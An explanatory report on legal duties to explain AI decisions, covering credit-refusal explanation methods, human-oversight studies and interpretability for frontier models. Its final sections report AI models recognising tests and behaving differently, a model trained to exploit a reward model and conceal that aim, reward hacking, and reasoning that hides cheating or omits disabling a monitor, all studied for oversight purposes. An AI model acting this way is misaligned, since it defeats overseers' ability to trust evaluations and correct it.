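The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

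### What binds a developer, and what a court could enforce

None of these instruments directly requires a private company to explain how its models work. The accord comes closest to a direct commitment by developers, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump himself called it morally binding. A court could not order a company to appoint the promised auditor based on the accord alone. If a company falsely told customers that it had been audited, a regulator might sue it for deception, but under consumer protection law that predates the accord.

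These documents can create legal duties for a developer mainly through contracts. Under M-26-04, agencies should make the disclosure terms material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A court could then decide whether the vendor had broken the contract. A vendor that lied about a material term could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These duties apply only to companies that sell to federal agencies, and the terms concern training, testing and bias.

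The memoranda bind the agencies, but OMB states in M-25-21 that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. If an agency ignores the requirement for human review, the disability claimant cannot sue to enforce the memorandum and would have to rely on the Constitution or the statute that provides her benefit. Executive Orders 14179 and 14409 each contain a clause under which the order creates no right enforceable against the government, and the Action Plan only makes recommendations.

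A president can put real pressure on developers through powers Congress has already granted, as the export control on Anthropic's model showed, but Trump has not used such a power to demand an explanation of a model's behaviour. He has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an order directing officials to identify state laws to challenge, and the following month the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to the Wilson Center. The borrower refused a loan is still in the strongest position of anyone in these examples, because a statute gives her a right to specific reasons and she can enforce it herself.

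## Do explanation methods give true reasons, and do the reasons help people?

A legal right to reasons does little good if the reasons are wrong. Lenders and employers with opaque models usually rely on post-hoc methods, which explain a decision after the model has made it, and researchers have found that these methods sometimes misstate how a model works. The main reason for a refusal can also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with, as it can with American lenders' scorecards. Choosing the main reason is harder when two faults in an application interact, as in the following example.

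### One refusal, several true answers

Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50 on this formula:

score = 0.80 − 0.30D − 0.10M − 0.20DM

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if she has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only to applicants with both problems, so the two together count against an applicant more than the sum of each alone.

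| High debt | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.80 | Approved |
| No | Yes | 0.70 | Approved |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 | Refused |

An applicant with both faults scores 0.20. To say how much each fault contributed, the bank needs a rule for dividing the last term, which belongs to neither fault alone. One widely used rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The bank starts with a reference applicant, switches the facts one at a time to those of the real applicant, and notes how much the score changes at each switch. It then averages over every possible order of switching. For a fact *i* among *n* facts:

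φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other facts, and v(S) is the score when the facts in *S* come from the real applicant and the rest from the reference. With two facts there are only two orders. Against a reference applicant with neither fault, who scores 0.80, the calculation is:

| Order of switching | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payment |
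|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.80 to 0.50, or −0.30 | 0.50 to 0.20, or −0.30 |
| Missed payment first | 0.70 to 0.20, or −0.50 | 0.80 to 0.70, or −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The two values add up to −0.60, the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.20. Debt accounts for two thirds of it, so the bank would list high debt first in its letter.

If we compare her with a different successful applicant, who has high debt but no missed payment and scores exactly 0.50, debt contributes 0 because both people have high debt. The missed payment contributes −0.30, the entire gap. The main reason has changed, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

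In practice, banks often use SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, with a whole group of people as the reference. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing this group also changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. For example, if nobody in the group has missed a payment, the missed payment overtakes debt as the main reason once more than 40% of the group has high debt. A neutral comparison rarely exists for data of this kind, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), so the bank can't avoid the choice by looking for one.

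A counterfactual explanation looks for changes that would have reversed the decision, instead of dividing up the score. Without the high debt the applicant would have scored 0.70, and without the missed payment 0.50, so fixing either problem alone would have brought approval. Unlike the Shapley values, this explanation depends on the pass mark. If the bank raised the pass mark to 0.75, the contributions would still be −0.40 and −0.20, but she would have to fix both problems. However, a counterfactual describes how the formula would respond to a change, not whether she can make that change. She can pay down her debt, but she can't remove a missed payment from her record unless it was recorded in error.

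### Which answer would satisfy the law?

American lenders must state their principal reasons, though Regulation B gives them some choice of method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the official commentary also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. These duties remain even though the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on complex algorithms in 2025.

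Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It compares a refused applicant with an approved profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile for each factor. Shanklin and colleagues find more support for a profile close to the cut-off, because a notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

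By that reasoning, the applicant in the example should be compared with the person who scored exactly 0.50, and the principal reason is the missed payment. But naming only the missed payment in the letter would mislead her, because lower debt alone would also have got her the loan, and by a wider margin. As with the scorecard, the bank should name both factors. This is also the safest way to follow the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

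In Europe, Article 86 of the AI Act requires the bank to explain the main elements of the decision, and the GDPR requires it to explain the procedure and principles actually applied. The applicant could not interpret the figures −0.40 and −0.20, however precise they looked, without knowing the comparison behind them. The bank could write that high debt and a missed payment both lowered her score, that they count for more in combination, and that she would have passed without either one. This would probably satisfy both laws, although no court has ruled on such a letter. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it might be enough to tell her only that she would have passed without either one, but then she would not learn about the extra penalty for having both, which she might want to challenge.

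Real credit models use many more facts, so a lender has to select a few. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the leading reason for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. They ran a simulation five times, with 400 refused applicants in each run. They compared each applicant first with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, then with the just-passing people the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for only 7%.

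One simulated applicant had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the broad sample, the late payment accounted for more than the whole gap in scores, and credit use slightly favoured the applicant. The similar applicants had all paid late too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. When the applicant was compared with them, credit use became the main reason, with almost twice the weight of the late payment. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. But Regulation B's commentary accepts comparisons with people at or slightly above the passing score, and both groups fit that description, so a lender could defend either explanation.

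### How often do explanation methods disagree?

A bank also has to choose a method, and Shapley values are only one option. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often encountered conflicting explanations. One described two methods that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing a loan.

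Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had rated. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the rating and used each method to rank the facts by importance. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite order. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset with twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, but the other four methods, which rate individual pixels, generally disagreed strongly with one another.

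In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A bank's data scientist faced with conflicting explanations could likewise choose by habit which reasons the bank officially gives an applicant.

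Studies since then have found both instability and some reassuring consistency. On the German loan data, LIME shared only six of its ten most important facts with the SHAP methods, according to *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025). *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) covers 100 retrained versions of a model that predicts credit-card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 versions and second in the other four, but a variable about repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. These rankings are for the model as a whole rather than for one customer's refusal.

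*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations for 120 individual cases when numerical facts were grouped into bands, as a bank might replace exact ages with age ranges. With three bands, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of its total weight, and many explanations changed even though the prediction did not. But the top three facts stayed the same, so somebody who read only those would not have noticed a difference.

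Refusal notices list only a few reasons, so it matters most that the top-ranked reasons stay the same. On this evidence, they often do after retraining and regrouping, but Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests that they are much less likely to when the comparison changes. Because many settings are defensible, whoever supplies an explanation can shape it by choosing among them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) raises this risk about vendors.

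### Testing whether an explanation is true

Disagreement does not prove that any of the explanations is false, since the bank's two answers in the example were both correct. To judge a single explanation, researchers test its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model did with a particular case. Shanklin and colleagues compare three such tests:

- Comprehensiveness: remove the facts that the explanation names. The score should change a lot.
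- Sufficiency: keep only the named facts. The score should stay about the same.
- Infidelity: alter the facts in various ways. The stated contributions should predict how the score changes.

An explanation of the loan refusal that names only debt does better on two measures than one that names only the missed payment. It does better on comprehensiveness because removing the debt raises the score by 0.50, while removing the missed payment raises it by 0.30. It does better on sufficiency because an applicant with debt alone scores 0.50, which is closer to the real 0.20 than the 0.70 of an applicant with a missed payment alone.

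The tests depend on the same choice of reference applicant as the explanations, so this result does not prove that debt is the true main reason. "Removing" a fault here means replacing it with the record of somebody who does not have it, which is the same comparison that favoured debt in the first place. If the bank used the high-debt applicant as its reference, "removing" debt would change nothing, and the missed payment would appear to be the main reason.

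The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose another lender applies the same fixed penalty to anyone with one or both of two faults, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names one fault passes the sufficiency test, because that fault alone triggers the penalty. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the other fault still triggers the penalty when the named one is removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. An auditor who reports only that an explanation is "faithful" therefore omits which test it passed and what comparison the test used.

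Researchers can at least measure how often an explanation method fails a fixed test. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports results for SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. On Californian house prices, both methods had a violation rate of 6%. On wine quality, the rate was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME, and the paper links these higher rates to the wine data's eleven correlated chemical measurements. Credit records also contain many correlated facts, such as a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use, so a lender should not assume that the lower rate applies to its own model. Switching methods is not a general remedy either, because no method performed best under all the conditions in the benchmark that *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes.

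### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model in every case, an organisation could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

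This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a simplified copy of the model. It is weaker against Shapley values, which a bank can calculate exactly for a small model, but these may still mislead because they compress the model's behaviour into one number per fact. Even though the loan formula is completely readable, there is no single main reason for the refusal. But the bank could print the four-row table in its letter, so the applicant would not have to trust anybody's summary.

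The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. Rudin, whom Nannini cites on this dispute, denies this for data made up of meaningful facts, such as an applicant's income or payment history. In credit scoring, readable models do seem modestly less accurate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that models combining many decision trees beat logistic regression, a readable model, by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". The tree-based models also beat neural networks on typical credit data, so a lender has little reason to use one.

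Even a modest loss of accuracy affects people. If an opaque model made one fewer mistake per hundred applications, a bank that decides 200,000 applications a year would avoid 2,000 mistakes, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. Those people would gain more from the accurate model than from a readable reason for a wrong refusal. But a bank can measure the gain in accuracy by training both kinds of model on the same records, and it seems reasonable to expect a lender that prefers the opaque model to show this comparison. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites research that found SHAP and LIME explanations become less stable when defaults are rare, which is a further reason to expect it.

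### Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

An explanation could be true and still not help the person who reads it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations lead to better understanding. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak at a certain place meant class A and a dip meant class B, but random peaks and dips hid the one that counted. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly decided the result. The band was in the right place for some participants and only partly overlapped the right place for others. After twenty practice rounds with feedback, all participants predicted the AI's answer for twenty new curves.

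| Overlap with the true location | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Guessing would have produced 50%, so explanations that were 70% correct were almost useless. The difference between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect explanations, many people stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so those given faulty ones may not have realised that they had learned nothing. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose an unfamiliar task so that nobody could rely on common sense. The participants therefore knew less about curves than a loan officer would know about credit.

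Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear model. Some had a version that used two facts about each apartment, others had one that used eight, and only some could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions made the same predictions for all but one unusual apartment.

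In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's price estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same result.

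Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. The later experiments give some support for this. In the third, 1,000 people first estimated every price on their own, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, the disadvantage nearly disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at predicting the model's output, which also fits this explanation.

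A developer or auditor with time to study the formula could still spot the bathroom problem, much as doctors could spot the asthma term in the pneumonia model, so this does not refute the case for readable models. But it is a reason not to simply show the formula to a busy recruiter. She might benefit more from a warning that a CV is unlike those the system handles well, and from writing down her own judgment before she sees the score.

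### Professionals who oversee a biased system

The participants in those experiments were not professionals, and a wrong apartment price harmed nobody. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, studied a situation closer to the one Article 14 of the AI Act addresses. The researchers, who worked mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

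Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

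Both AI groups saw explanations from LIME, shown as plus and minus signs beside each fact. In the generic version, "Male" could carry two plus signs and "Female" two minus signs. The researchers also told the group using this version that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, a plainer warning than most overseers in real offices would get.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the biased AI than the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the biased AI led to discrimination against women and Italians.

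The professionals often ignored the advice, so this was not simply automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. People overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the biased one more readily when it agreed with them. Advice that people often reject can still change the overall result if it is always biased in the same direction.

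The study cannot show whether the explanations helped or harmed, because no group received the AI's advice without them. But a visible and accurate sign of bias, together with a warning, was not enough to prevent discrimination. The pay scheme may have contributed, since most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. Employers also reward results, though, and in follow-up interviews professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

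An experiment at the University of Washington found much stronger compliance with AI recommendations than the European study did. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives a much higher figure than the European study's 55%. One likely reason is that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so their CVs gave participants no grounds for rejecting the advice, whereas applicants in the European study differed in education, income and interview scores. Compliance is therefore likely to vary with the task, and employers should test it with their own recruiters.

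How people read explanations may make bias harder to notice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to an explanation depends on how surprising it is. A recruiter who already suspects that career breaks are a bad sign may barely look at an explanation that lists one, although that is when she most needs to question it.

### Do explanations help applicants contest a decision?

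An applicant needs to find a mistake in her file, object to a factor that should not count, or learn what would change the outcome. Unlike a recruiter, she does not have to predict what the model would do with other people or decide when to trust it. An explanation that overloads a recruiter with 600 CVs to sort might suit an applicant with an evening to read about her own case.

Choosing reasons by Shapley value can omit the factor whose correction would help an applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model in which a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the lender had recorded the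 applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice, but the notice would not prompt her to check it.

An explanation can also be true and still lead to a second refusal. In the loan example, fixing either problem was enough, but under many benefit rules, each condition can disqualify a person on its own. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether language models account for this when they explain refusals. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which was enough to exclude it. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high but did not mention the home. If the family had reduced only its assets and reapplied, the authority would have refused it again.

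Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations that 20 language models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, giving only one correct reason almost never told people enough to reverse the decision. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would have left the person still refused after acting on them. The strongest models did much better, and their explanations made approval possible in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, though many models still did poorly when there were four or more. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal improved the results of every openly available model that had room to improve.

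The stated reasons were correct, so checking their accuracy did not reveal the problem. A strong language model did detect it when Arunkumar V asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Authorities that enforce Article 86 could ask the same question about letters from an employer or a benefit office. They would also have to allow for facts that nobody can change. In the three sets of benefit rules, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons left the person with no realistic way to qualify, and an honest letter would have to tell them that.

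Arunkumar V calculated these outcomes from the rules and did not give the explanations to real applicants. The experiments with people measured how well participants predicted a model's output, estimated prices or chose between candidates. None tested whether someone who receives an explanation under Article 86 is more likely to get a wrong decision corrected. Researchers could test this by placing a known error in each participant's file. Half the participants would receive a short letter with the score and the cut-off, and the other half would also receive the main factors and the data behind them. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the error and got the decision changed.

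## Could regulators rely on interpretability to judge the most capable models?

An explanation of a loan refusal concerns one decision about one person, but an official who assesses one of the most capable AI models needs to know whether it will behave after release as it did in tests. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 office tasks, each with an easy chance to delete the logs that record its actions, and it never deletes them. The evaluators could not tell from these results whether the model avoids tampering with logs wherever it works or left them alone because it detected that the tasks were artificial.

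Behavioural tests can also miss an aim that a model does not state. A coding model might write good software while choosing whatever answers earn the highest rating, and nobody would notice until the highest-rated answer was no longer the best one. Evaluators can ask the model about its aims, but *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answer may be informative but is obviously unreliable.

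Models now recognise tests more often. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", as quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page carried a report that OpenAI had found its newer models increasingly do this.

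### How researchers look inside a model

Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability to tell the two explanations of the clean results apart. They start by recording the network's activations. For each word or part of a word, they save the list of numbers, *a*, that a chosen layer produces.

Regulators cannot learn much from single entries in that list. Amodei writes that his colleagues at Anthropic found a few units in language models that represented one concept, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. A model can store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, an arrangement called superposition.

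Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of recurring patterns, or features:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each *d* is a pattern of activity across many units, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. If *â* is the rewritten version of *a*, training tries to make this quantity small:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

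The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. For each word, most of the *f* values end up at zero, and a researcher can examine the few that remain.

The next step is to work out what each feature means, usually from the passages of text in which it is strongest. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, far too many for people to label, so its researchers had an AI system write the labels. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, 30 million is at most about 3% of the concepts.

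A label is only a guess until somebody tests it. Researchers do this by changing the feature while the model is running:

a′ = a + c × dᵢ

A positive *c* strengthens feature *i* and a negative one weakens it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activates "Texas" and then "Austin". If replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to Sacramento, the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

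In the log example, evaluators would look for a feature that is active when a model treats its situation as a test. They would weaken it and run the 1,000 tasks again. Suppose the model now deletes the logs in 40 of them. Because any such interference might make a model behave oddly, the evaluators would also have to weaken some unrelated features by the same amount. If that didn't lead the model to delete logs, the earlier clean results had depended on the model recognising the test.

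If the model still deleted nothing, the evaluators would learn much less. The model might be safe, or they might have weakened the wrong feature, or only one of several that have the same effect. A regulator could reasonably delay a release because of the 40 deletions, but a test with no deletions would not be enough to justify approving it.

### The search for a planted objective

It is hard to know how well such investigations work on real models, because nobody has a full list of a real model's faults to check the findings against. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made a model with a known fault. They trained it to exploit errors in a reward model, the automated scorer that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer. For example, the model had learned that the scorer supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate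 even where it did not belong. It also learned to conceal this aim when asked about it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour.

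The experiment is good evidence that investigators need more access than chatting with a model provides, which matters for how the EU's AI Office uses its power to request access to models. It is weaker evidence that interpretability itself helps. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered more. The other teams knew they were looking for a fault, and the organisers could tell them when they had found it. An official who found nothing in a new model would not know whether to stop looking.

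### How developers use these methods

In 2025, Anthropic ran something close to the log experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved moderately more often. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple activation steering worked better in this research than more complex methods. Steering doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can subtract the average activations on prompts that look like real use from the average on prompts that look like tests, and use the difference as the pattern to weaken.

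Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Partly because of results like this one, his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chooses problems where it can measure whether a method helps.

The same concerns appear in safety assessments of 2026 models. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The report also assesses loss of control and the model's alignment, including cheating on tasks. A developer can investigate all of these partly or wholly by observing the model's behaviour, so a report that covers them does not show that anyone examined the model's internals.

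Outside the large laboratories, Goodfire has built detectors for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating and can be detected as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. The paper's example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

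Goodfire's detectors are probes, which are much simpler than a search through millions of features. A basic probe is a logistic regression like the bank's, but its inputs are activations instead of income and missed payments. Researchers collect examples of a model cheating and examples of it working honestly, then fit the weights to separate the two. Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

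Even a very accurate probe produces many false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose it catches 99% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest actions. If a model takes a million actions and cheats in 100 of them, the probe will flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in 100 is correct. These alarms are useful for deciding which actions a person or a second system should examine, but an authority that suspended a model after every alarm would nearly always be acting on a false one.

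### Reasoning that the model writes down

A model's chain of thought is a second source of evidence, which people can read without special tools. If the model in the log example wrote "this looks like a test, so I should leave the logs alone", evaluators could quickly see why it left them alone. But to rely on this evidence, they need to know how often a model writes down what actually influenced it.

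In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained models in settings where cheating earned a reward. The models learned to cheat on nearly every question, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

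These models are now old, and the hints were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

A regulator does not need every sentence of a model's reasoning to be accurate, as long as the reasoning reveals what matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect important influences or behaviour from the text. A model might give three true reasons for changing some code but omit a fourth, that the change would disable a monitor, and the overseer would miss the danger. Monitorability varied sharply between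 model families, so good results for one company's model would be little reason to trust another's.

This evidence may be best on hard tasks, including some of those that worry regulators most. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that a model working at the limit of its ability probably needs to store intermediate steps in its written reasoning. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without mentioning a hint, but planning a long cyberattack without notes would be much harder.

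New designs could weaken this argument. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch story, describes reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model pass its activations through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. The model does more of its reasoning internally, so it may need to write down less. An AI control researcher commenting on Nanda's essay thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of supervision would reason in ways people cannot observe. If so, regulators would have to depend more on probes and other internal methods, or on limits to what a model can do.

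### How a legal duty could spoil the evidence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

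As a rough illustration, suppose the model cheated 100 times in a sample taken at the start, and that actual cheating rose as much as the signs of it did:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 100 | 126 |
| Cheating mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Cheating not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any product, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

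A legislator could cause the same damage on purpose. For example, a rule could bar the release of any model whose reasoning mentions cheating in more than 1% of tasks. A company could comply by making the model more honest, or by training it to leave out such remarks. The second is probably easier, and an inspector who read only the reasoning could not tell which the company had done. Requiring companies to show customers the full chain of thought carries a similar risk, because they would have a commercial reason to make it look respectable.

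Training can also make internal methods less reliable. If the law set a maximum score on a particular probe, a developer could train the model until the score fell. The model might then cheat less, or it might represent cheating in a form that the probe does not detect. To keep the evidence useful, developers have to leave some monitors out of training, and regulators have to know whether they did. The law could safely require developers to disclose this kind of information. For example, a developer that has to report whether it rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning during training gains nothing by making that reasoning look cleaner. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is about this kind of disclosure.

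### How reliable could interpretability become?

Amodei, the best-known optimist, wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but he worried that models would become extremely powerful sooner. He supported controls on chip exports to China partly because an American lead of a year or two might give the research time to catch up. Anthropic's own target was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

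He also has a commercial interest. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. But he did not ask governments to make the scan compulsory, because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do.

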